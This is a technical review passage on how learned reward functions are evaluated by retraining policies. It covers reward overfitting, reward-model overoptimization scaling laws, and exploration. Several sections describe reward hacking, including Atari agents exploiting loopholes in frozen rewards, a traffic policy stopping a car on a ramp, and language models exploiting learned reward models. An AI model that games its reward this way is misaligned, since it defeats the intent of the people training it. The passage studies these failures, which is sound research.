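Training code often adjusts rewards before the learning algorithm uses them. Dividing them by a running estimate of their standard deviation largely cancels a change of scale, so in the two-action example the original and doubled rewards would produce the same policy. Other adjustments can change which policy is optimal. For example, clipping all rewards at 1 makes a reward of 3 equal to a reward of 1.

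Subtracting the average reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, since it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. It matters when the agent can end an episode. If the reward is −1 at each step until the agent finds the exit, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward zero, so the agent has no incentive to leave.

When a reward is learned from preferences between segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both segments' sums equally, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. In a new task with episodes of variable length, that constant affects whether the policy prolongs an episode or ends it. Normalization may remove this problem or create it, so a paper that omits its normalization settings does not fully describe its optimizer.

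### Hungry Thirsty and the overfitted reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how much these effects matter when ranking many rewards, using hand-written rewards in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with some walls in between. At each step, the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. The agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true return is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

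A reward in this study is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent 0 when it is hungry and 1 when it is not, regardless of thirst. The first number in each pair is for when the agent is thirsty, and the second is for when it is not. Other rewards might, for example, give something for not being thirsty, because drinking is a necessary step toward eating.

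Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment a learning context. They say that a reward r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁, drawn from a wider distribution D, if some other reward r₂ exists such that

- in D₁, policies trained on r₁ have a higher average true return than policies trained on r₂;
- across D, policies trained on r₁ have a lower average true return than policies trained on r₂.

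The definition adapts overfitting from supervised learning, replacing hypotheses with rewards and data with learning contexts. It depends only on the scores, so a reward can be overfit even if its optimal policy is perfect.

In the first set of experiments, they let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed rewards that obviously favored drinking forever, which left 5,196 rewards. They varied either the discount factor or the learning rate, and trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes each on every combination of reward and setting. In the second set, they trained four algorithms for 5,000 episodes on each of 107 rewards written by experts. The algorithms were PPO; advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler policy-gradient method; double deep Q-network (DDQN), a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks; and ordinary Q-learning.

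They then ranked the rewards by score in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order in two contexts minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | < 0.01 |
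| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | < 0.01 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | < 0.01 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 0.41 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.12 means that two contexts give the same order for about 56 percent of reward pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even the highest correlation, 0.25 between PPO and A2C, means agreement on only about 62 percent. How well a reward does with one algorithm or discount factor is therefore a very weak predictor of how well it does with another.

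The best reward also differed within every pair of hyperparameter settings and within five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best on the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the true reward multiplied by 0.55 and then lowered by 0.05. Because episodes have a fixed length, the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The higher score must therefore come from optimization, or from chance, since each score is an average over only ten agents.

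The most striking case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The score counts hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, so it can't exceed a million, and a score of 107 means that A2C's agents hardly ever ate.

### How far the rank correlations can be trusted

Some of the disagreement between contexts is probably noise. Booth and colleagues do not report how well two rankings agree when the same context is run twice with different seeds, which is the natural baseline. If that correlation were only 0.3, for example, the 0.12 across contexts would look much less dramatic.

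Their own follow-up shows how large the noise can be. They trained 30 more agents on the reward with the extreme scores and calculated 90 percent bounds of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. These bounds are centered on the average, so the new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap between the algorithms was real, but little more than half as large as before. Such shrinkage is normal when researchers remeasure the most extreme of many results.

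The discount factor is a clearer case. Booth and colleagues ran Q-learning another 1,000 times with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1]. The bounds were 4,965 to 20,234 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 86,653 to 101,922 for 0.8. Seed noise could not plausibly explain that difference.

It is less certain what we can infer about optimization from the low correlations. The screening removed only the most obviously wrong rewards, so the 5,196 that remained may not all have the same optimal policy. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal for a given reward, so part of the disagreement between discount factors may be reward error that appears under one and not the other. The correlation between learning rates was just as low, and that comparison does not have this problem because the learning rate affects only training.

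The score also counts every episode from the start of training, so a reward that trains a mediocre policy quickly can outscore one that trains an excellent policy slowly. Retraining tests usually score the finished policy, and rankings of finished policies might agree better, particularly after long training.

The study also covers only one domain, and its rewards were written by hand. Learned rewards might be more alike than the study's 5,196 if they all come from the same data, or they might contain irregularities that no person would write. The study shows that a ranking of rewards can depend heavily on the optimizer, but it doesn't measure how much a ranking of learned rewards typically depends on it.

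### Thirty experts design a reward

The same paper examined what happens when people tune a reward by training agents on it. In a separate survey, 92 percent of 24 practitioners said they had tuned their latest reward this way. Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty. Those with the ten best agents received a bonus. On average, people tried 4.1 different rewards, and 97 percent of the participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward.

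Booth and colleagues first tested the submitted rewards without reinforcement learning. They used value iteration to find an approximately optimal policy for each reward and compared its true return with that of the optimal policy for the true reward. Any failures were therefore due to the reward alone. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. One expert's failed reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gave the agent positive reward for being hungry as long as it wasn't thirsty, so in the larger layout the optimal policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

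They then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easier layout. They trained PPO, A2C and DDQN with fixed hyperparameters on every reward each participant had tried. A participant had overfit if an earlier reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 with at least one of the three algorithms. By this standard, 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent) had overfit.

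One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The largest value in the final reward is 100 times as large as before, and this larger scale may have hurt DDQN's training. But the proportions also changed, and nobody tested the two changes separately.

The 68 percent figure may be too high because it compares averages over only ten runs. In the extreme case above, DDQN's ten-run average differed from its later 30-run average by about 93,000. Most differences would be smaller, since that case was picked for being extreme, but a margin of 20,000 could still arise by chance, and each participant's several earlier rewards and three algorithms gave more chances to exceed it.

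*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) lists overfitting to an algorithm or environment among the drawbacks of judging rewards by the policies they train. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) develops a method that deliberately adapts the reward to the learner's current policy, so two learners on the same task receive different rewards. This makes sense for training a particular agent quickly, but dependence on the learner is a source of error when judging a reward for use by other agents.

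### Soft actor-critic against PPO on recovered rewards

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for rewards learned from demonstrations. It compares PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns only from data from its current policy, with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also reuses data from earlier versions of its policy. SAC maximizes return plus an entropy bonus.

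Zhang and colleagues trained AIRL's sampler with either PPO or SAC, which produced two kinds of reward. They then trained new policies on each kind with either PPO or SAC, in environments that differed from the original. They tested five such transfers, with five seeds each. Three moved the reward between mazes with different walls, one moved it to an ant with disabled legs, and one moved it to an ant with legs twice as long.

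Retraining with SAC on the reward from the PPO version of AIRL gave the best results in all five transfers, close to those of SAC trained on the true reward. Retraining with PPO on the same kind of reward came close to these results only in the first maze. Rewards from the SAC version of AIRL gave poor results with either algorithm.

A laboratory that retrained only with PPO would therefore have rated the PPO-learned rewards much lower in four of the five transfers. The experiment does not show whether PPO had trouble with these rewards in particular or with the changed environments in general. That would require a control that trains PPO on the true reward in the same environments, but the only such control used SAC. The failure of the SAC-learned rewards is better evidence against the rewards themselves, since two quite different algorithms both did badly on them.

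Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier papers reporting poor transfer from AIRL used it unfairly as a baseline, because they used either SAC to learn the reward or PPO or TRPO to retrain. In the new experiments, AIRL with the favorable combination beat a later method, off-policy inverse reinforcement learning (OPIRL), in every transfer. The retraining algorithm can thus affect which method performs better, although Zhang and colleagues had an interest in finding good settings for AIRL. Rewards saved at six points late in AIRL's training all transferred well, so the success did not depend on one lucky version of the reward.

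Why the SAC-learned rewards failed is less clear. Zhang and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus. They derive that a state-only reward learned with SAC has the form

R̂(s) = R(s) + γ E[f(s′)] − f(s) + γα E[log π(a′ | s′)]

where f is some function of the state and α is the weight on entropy. The last term depends on the policy in the training environment, and so on its dynamics. A reward that contains it might mislead a new policy when the dynamics change.

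This explanation has two problems. First, the proof assumes that AIRL reproduces the policy that is optimal without an entropy bonus. If each state has a single best action, that policy is deterministic, so log π is zero for every action it takes and the extra term disappears. Second, Fu and colleagues used a large entropy bonus in their maze, and their state-only reward transferred almost perfectly.

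Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation for what appears to be the same experiment. They argue that off-policy methods weight old data by the ratio between the current policy's probabilities and those of the policy that collected it. This ratio varies when the two policies differ, which makes the updates noisy and interferes with recovering the reward. But the usual implementation of SAC does not use this weighting, so the argument may not apply to it.

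An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help distinguish between the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), as AIRL's sampler in the maze. The returns varied widely over ten seeds and the gradients shrank toward zero, so the attempt gave little evidence about transfer.

### Do rankings of methods survive a change of optimizer?

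No published study seems to have frozen rewards from several methods and retrained on each with several algorithms. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It learned rewards from 3,186 ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic and used them in two ways.

One test was to compute complete routes from the learned rewards. A simple linear reward, learned by maximum causal entropy, did best, with routes that deviated from the real ones by 45.6 kilometers at the point of greatest separation. The same solver, soft value iteration, produced deviations of 947 kilometers with the neural network reward from AIRL and 1,030 kilometers with the one from PEMIRL, a variant that also infers hidden preferences for each ship.

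The other, a retraining test, trained a new PPO agent on each frozen reward. Here the order was reversed, and the linear reward did worst. Agents trained on the AIRL reward reached the goal in 59.1 percent of episodes, and agents trained on the PEMIRL reward in 59.2 percent.

The reversal is due partly to a change in the measure, not only to the optimizer. The first test checks whether a route resembles a real voyage, while the second checks only whether the ship arrives, which it can do even after an enormous detour. Isolating the optimizer's effect would require scoring the solver's routes and PPO's routes the same way.

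### Seeds and implementation details

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same reward can differ widely even with identical settings. Booth and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) as an example of long-standing concern about hyperparameters, network architectures and high variance in reinforcement learning.

Results from newer algorithms still vary between seeds. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) trained several algorithms on a simulated treasure-collecting robot with ten seeds each. On one reported measure, taken over the last tenth of three million steps, TD3 averaged 31.69 with a spread of 13.27, and SAC averaged 11.04 with a spread of 10.36. The amount of variation can also depend on the reward. In the Arctic study, AIRL and PEMIRL had almost identical success rates, but their spreads over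 three seeds were 1.1 and 5.2 percentage points.

Implementation details are harder to average out because every run in a laboratory usually shares the same code. Orsini and colleagues found in 2021 that details such as normalization and regularization can affect adversarial imitation learning as much as the choice of algorithm. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues cite this finding and respond to it by holding the data, features, training budget and seeds fixed while changing one part of the reward model at a time. This makes their comparison between rewards fairer, but they still test every reward with a single implementation of PPO.

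## How stronger optimization exposes flaws that weaker optimization misses

Changing a seed or a learning rate shifts a reward's score in ways that are hard to predict, but optimizing harder has a more regular effect. The true return usually rises at first, but it later levels off or falls if the policy can exploit a flaw in the learned reward. A retraining test measures the true return at only one point in this process, so its result depends on when training stops.

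### Selecting for quality and error together

Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question and a learned reward picks the one with the highest score. Each answer's score is its true quality plus an error. The chosen answer is probably good, but it probably also has an error in its favor, because both raise the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, in which quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, the average true quality of answers with a learned score of x is

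x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If errors vary as much as quality does, each extra point of learned score brings half a point of true quality. This fraction is the same at every score, so selecting harder keeps improving the answers, though by less than their scores rise.

True quality can fall only if large errors are more common among the top scores than this simple model implies. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward may keep rising with length after extra text stops helping.

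An invented example shows how a rare error can dominate the selected answers. Ordinary answers have a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their learned score equals their true quality. One answer in 1,000 has a defect that gives it a learned score of 10 and a true quality of −5. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

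| n | Chance that a defective answer wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

This reward would look good in a test that stopped at 100 samples. It would also look good in a check of its scores on random answers, since 999 out of 1,000 would be right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the problem more formally, using a learned reward that is a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favor. In one of its examples, optimizing such a reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward seemed predictive in training.

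### Measures of optimization strength

The simplest measure of optimization strength is the number of training steps, but a step of one algorithm may change the policy far more than a step of another. For best-of-n sampling, the natural measure is n. A third measure is the capacity of the policy network, usually measured by its number of parameters. Capacity limits how complicated a strategy the policy can learn.

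Researchers who work on language models often use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = E_π[ log π(y) − log π₀(y) ]

Here y is a response from the trained policy, and the unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If the starting policy chooses evenly among 100 responses and the trained policy always gives the same one, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues use the formula

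KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization strength across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize, meaning to push the learned reward so far that the true reward falls. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

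Part of the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the starting policy opens half its answers with "Certainly" and the trained policy opens all of them that way. This habit adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence even if the word affects neither reward. Choosing the best of four answers adds only 0.64 nats and can improve the answers considerably. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend KL for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods.

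Another option is to measure optimization by the learned score, since training optimizes it directly. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against learned score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. At the same learned score, reinforcement learning still had a lower true reward at first, but it later reached a higher peak.

The learned score works well for comparing optimizers on one frozen reward. Comparing two rewards this way requires a common scale, because a learned reward's scale is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set each reward model's average score on the starting policy to zero and rescaled its scores to best fit the preference data.

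### How true reward rises and falls in language models

Most quantitative work on this subject builds on the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Measuring true reward with human judges would have required a very large number of labels, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model also labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 90 percent were used to fit smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the rest were kept for validation. Gao and colleagues then optimized each of these learned rewards with best-of-n sampling and PPO, usually starting from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

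With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gain in true reward over the starting policy:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the learned reward. A higher α makes the gain rise faster, and a higher β makes it fade sooner. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d.

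Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. More preference data also helped, although models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

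These curves are smooth and fit well, but they come from one type of task and mostly default PPO settings. The judge was also a reward model of the same kind as those it was used to evaluate. If they share a flaw, such as scoring confident answers too highly, exploiting it would look like a real gain in the experiment.

### Two rewards that change places

The best-of-n formula shows how the budget can determine which of two rewards does better in a retraining test. Suppose reward A has α = 1.0 and β = 0.20, and reward B has α = 0.7 and β = 0.07. Optimizing for reward A improves the answers faster at first, but the gains also shrink faster as optimization increases.

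| d | Samples needed (n) | True reward with A | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.68 |

The curves cross near d = 2.3, or about 560 samples per question. A laboratory that draws 100 samples per question would therefore choose A, by 1.18 to 1.08, while one that draws 1,000 would choose B, by 1.29 to 1.25.

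The true reward with A is still rising when B overtakes it, because A's curve doesn't peak until d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Someone who watched only A's curve would see no sign of a problem at that point. Best-of-n can't reach the last row in practice, since nobody would draw 24 million answers to each question. Training can reach that distance from the starting policy, but its curve would have a different shape.

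The numbers are invented, but the formula allows such a reversal whenever one reward has both a higher α and a high enough β. If the experimenter can stop at the best point for each reward, B gives the larger gain, 1.75 compared with 1.25. At a large enough d, the formula gives a negative gain for both.

### Later tests of these curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments of which answer is better in place of the true reward. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall therefore appear in these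 methods too, but the data don't show which formula describes them.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, addressed a question that Gao and colleagues had left open: how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They model the true reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the expected gain is at most

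σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data has a simple explanation. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger KL budget no longer raises the bound.

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling achieved with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M.

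A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the smallest model learned from noisy labels. So the exact formula is uncertain, but the peak clearly grows very slowly with data. Over the 500-fold increase in comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

This result supports the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain grows roughly in proportion to d. It doesn't explain why true reward later falls. In the proof that the bound is achievable, the learned reward is the average true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that harder cannot lower the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They trained no policies, so the reinforcement learning formula still needs a test on current models.

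### Frozen rewards in Atari games

A falling true return is easier to interpret when the experimenter also records the learned return. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) recorded both returns for nine Atari games. They first trained an agent while still updating the reward with new preferences. They then froze the reward from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

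New agents trained on the finished reward did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, though a finished reward might be expected to make the game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. For each of these three games, Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run in which the learned return rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward.

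These plots rule out the most obvious training failure, because the agents were still getting better at maximizing the frozen rewards. Those rewards must therefore have ranked some bad behavior above good behavior. The AIRL rewards in PointMaze may have failed for the same reason.

Checking the learned rewards on recorded play might not have revealed that they could be exploited. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards on the play of successfully trained agents, and in most games the two agreed reasonably well when the preference labels came from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward learned from such labels matched the game score well, yet a new agent trained on the frozen reward found a loophole in it.

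The original agents avoided lasting damage because the labeler could mark exploitative behavior as bad soon after it appeared. The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such updates could help. Suppose someone refits the reward k times during training, at equal distances along the way, and assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Each stage then contributes a gain of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

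d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain is higher by βd log k than with a single frozen reward. Gao and colleagues calculated this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, but it offers one reason a sampler can do better than a relearner even when both move equally far from the same starting policy.

### Abrupt drops in control tasks

The language model curves bend gradually, which suggests that an experimenter might see a decline coming. Results from control tasks are less reassuring. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied nine flawed rewards for highway traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote these rewards by hand rather than learning them from data, but otherwise followed the procedure of a retraining test.

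The main experiments varied the number of parameters in the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks produced a lower true return for five of the nine rewards. For four of those five, the drop was abrupt and came with a new kind of behavior.

One of the traffic rewards measured average speed, but the true reward depended on commuting time. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

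In the pandemic task, the flawed reward left out political cost. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward penalized the early restrictions because they were politically unpopular.

An experimenter who extrapolated from several small networks would have missed these drops. Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even when the true return fell. They calculated the correlation over 30 episodes, once with a policy from the first 1 percent of training and once with the policy that had the highest flawed reward. It was lower for the second policy but usually still high. A high correlation on typical behavior is therefore weak evidence about what happens under strong optimization.

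Pan and colleagues also tried other ways of making agents more capable. In Riverraid, they used a reward that did not penalize jerky movement enough, and the true return rose for a while and then fell as training continued. Their summary table nevertheless lists no drop for this reward, presumably because the table is based on network size. Whether a reward looks safe can therefore depend on how optimization strength is measured.

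The evidence on action resolution and observations is harder to interpret. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps, and finer control led to a lower true return. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true return tended to fall slightly. In both tasks, the score on the flawed reward stayed about the same. A policy's true return can therefore change while its score on the flawed reward does not, which is a different problem from overoptimization.

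It is not clear why some declines are smooth and others sudden, but averaging may be the reason. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and a language model may start exploiting the reward at a different point for each one, which would make the average decline smooth. The traffic task has one main exploit that a policy either uses or doesn't, so the decline would be sudden.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

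*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, described earlier, used three of the same simulations. Its method starts with a flawed, hand-written reward and adds a learned correction. In each round, the researchers trained a policy on the current reward for a fixed number of steps, collected simulated preferences between its episodes and those of a reference policy, and refitted the correction.

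They later trained new policies on the repaired rewards, for longer than policies had been trained during the repair. The traffic policies stayed about as good, the pandemic policies improved, and only the glucose policies showed the decline described earlier. In this version of the glucose task, the true reward was the patient's health and the flawed reward emphasized the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues used the reverse.

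The decline may result from how the reward was repaired. Each preference compared an episode from the reference policy with one from a policy trained for the fixed number of steps. If a policy can exploit a flaw only after longer training, the flaw doesn't appear in these episodes, so the preferences don't correct it.

The paper also proves that a repaired reward's optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy once the optimal policy stops changing between rounds. But the theorem assumes perfect optimization in every round and noise-free preferences that cover all the relevant episodes. In the experiments, the preferences described partly trained policies, so the guarantee doesn't apply to further training.

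The researchers advise training for the same number of steps as the repair used. This makes sense for someone who wants a good policy and will use the same algorithm, network and settings, because the preferences cover the behavior that this much training tends to produce. In the pandemic task, however, following the advice would have meant missing an improvement.

The advice is less useful when anything else changes. With a faster algorithm or a higher learning rate, the policy could find the uncorrected flaw within the same number of steps. The learned return might be a better signal. If the new policy scores well above every policy from the repair process, it has probably moved beyond the behavior that the preferences covered. The study did not test this rule, and it could fail if a flaw produces bad behavior without an unusually high learned return.

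The researchers tested the original number of training steps, which was lower than in an earlier study, before adopting it. Policies trained on the true reward still reached or came close to the best achievable true return, and policies trained on the original flawed reward still consistently learned to exploit it. But a repaired reward can have a different flaw that takes longer to exploit, as may have happened in the glucose task.

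### When more training helps a good reward

The strongest available optimizer gives the strictest test of a reward with exploitable flaws. But a good reward can fail under weak training and pass under strong training, as the one in the cleaning example did. In a real case, extra training on the repaired pandemic reward raised the true return.

Pan and colleagues found another case in Riverraid. They rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks typically earned a higher true return, even though one would expect avoiding shooting to lower the score, because they flew better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, but the general trend with network size was still positive.

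Splitting the total loss into reward error and optimization effect explains both patterns. As training approaches an optimal policy for the learned reward, the optimization effect approaches zero and the total loss approaches the reward error. A strong enough optimizer therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the reward error, whether the score improves or worsens.

The estimate doesn't necessarily become more accurate with each increase in optimization. In the example with the rare defective answers, the average true quality rises from 1.5 at 10 samples to 1.8 at 100, although it eventually approaches −5. The result at 100 samples is therefore more misleading than the result at 10, even though the optimization is stronger. An experimenter who sees true quality rise with more optimization still can't tell whether the reward is good or its flaw has yet to appear.

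Larger policies don't always expose more flaws in a learned reward. Gao and colleagues optimized the same learned rewards with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to overoptimize sooner. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and true reward was nearly the same. The study compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, so it doesn't contradict the drops in true reward that Pan and colleagues found over much larger ranges.

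The study of direct alignment algorithms found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. In those methods, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller model may be a less accurate reward model as well as a weaker optimizer. A retraining test keeps the reward fixed while the policy's size changes, so this result may not apply to such a test.

For a given algorithm, more training steps count as stronger optimization only if they raise the learned return. If training becomes unstable and both the learned and true returns fall, the extra steps have weakened the optimization, so the lower true return is not evidence against the learned reward.

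## Why exploration decides which errors in a reward are found

Longer training can expose an error in a learned reward only if the agent reaches a transition where the error occurs. Algorithms such as PPO and SAC receive one reward value for each transition the agent makes, and no information about the reward on any other transition.

Suppose two reward functions differ on only a few transitions, and someone trains a policy on each with the same random seed. The two runs are identical until the agent first makes one of those transitions. If it never does, the final policies and their scores are the same. The agent's network may estimate the value of states it hasn't visited, but those estimates depend only on rewards it has received, so they are also the same in both runs.

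A bad reward can pass a retraining test if the agent never reaches the errors in it, because those errors then can't lower the score. A good reward can also fail the test if the agent never reaches the goal. Solvers such as soft value iteration don't depend on exploration in this way, because they use the reward of every transition in the environment.

### Long training and wide exploration

How widely an agent explores depends on its starting policy, the randomness in its actions, any entropy bonus, and any extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Each of these differs from optimization strength. The two invented runs below train on the same flawed reward.

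| | Long, narrow run | Short, wide run |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of reaching the flaw in one episode | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of reaching it at least once | 1% | 99.995% |

The narrow run has 100 times as many training steps as the wide run, but it will almost certainly miss the flaw. The wide run will almost certainly reach the flaw, but may end before the policy learns to exploit it. The reward could therefore score well in both runs despite the flaw.

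Random actions reach distant states slowly. An agent that steps left or right at random along a corridor is typically about √n cells from its start after n steps, so it needs around 10,000 steps to get 100 cells away. An agent that keeps going in one direction gets there in 100 steps. Adding noise to individual actions therefore mostly helps an agent find reward errors close to its usual path.

Exploration also tends to narrow during training. Suppose an agent has four possible moves and can reach a flaw only by making eight particular moves in a row. If it moves at random, its chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 65,536. Now suppose it has learned to make a different move 90 percent of the time at each of those points, with the other three moves splitting the remaining 10 percent equally. The chance falls to about 1 in 656 billion, so more training at that stage adds almost nothing to the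 chance of finding the flaw.

### The arithmetic of discovery

If each episode independently reaches a flaw with probability p, the chance that N episodes reach it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a flaw in each episode, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is about 9.5 percent after 10,000 episodes, 63 percent after 100,000 and 99.995 percent after a million. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 300,000 episodes.

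Running more seeds helps, but the result is easy to misread. With nine runs of 10,000 episodes each, the chance that at least one reaches the flaw is 59 percent. Suppose exactly one run does, and learns to exploit it. If that run has a true return of 10 and the others have 90, the average is still 81. An experimenter might dismiss the only run that found the flaw as a bad seed.

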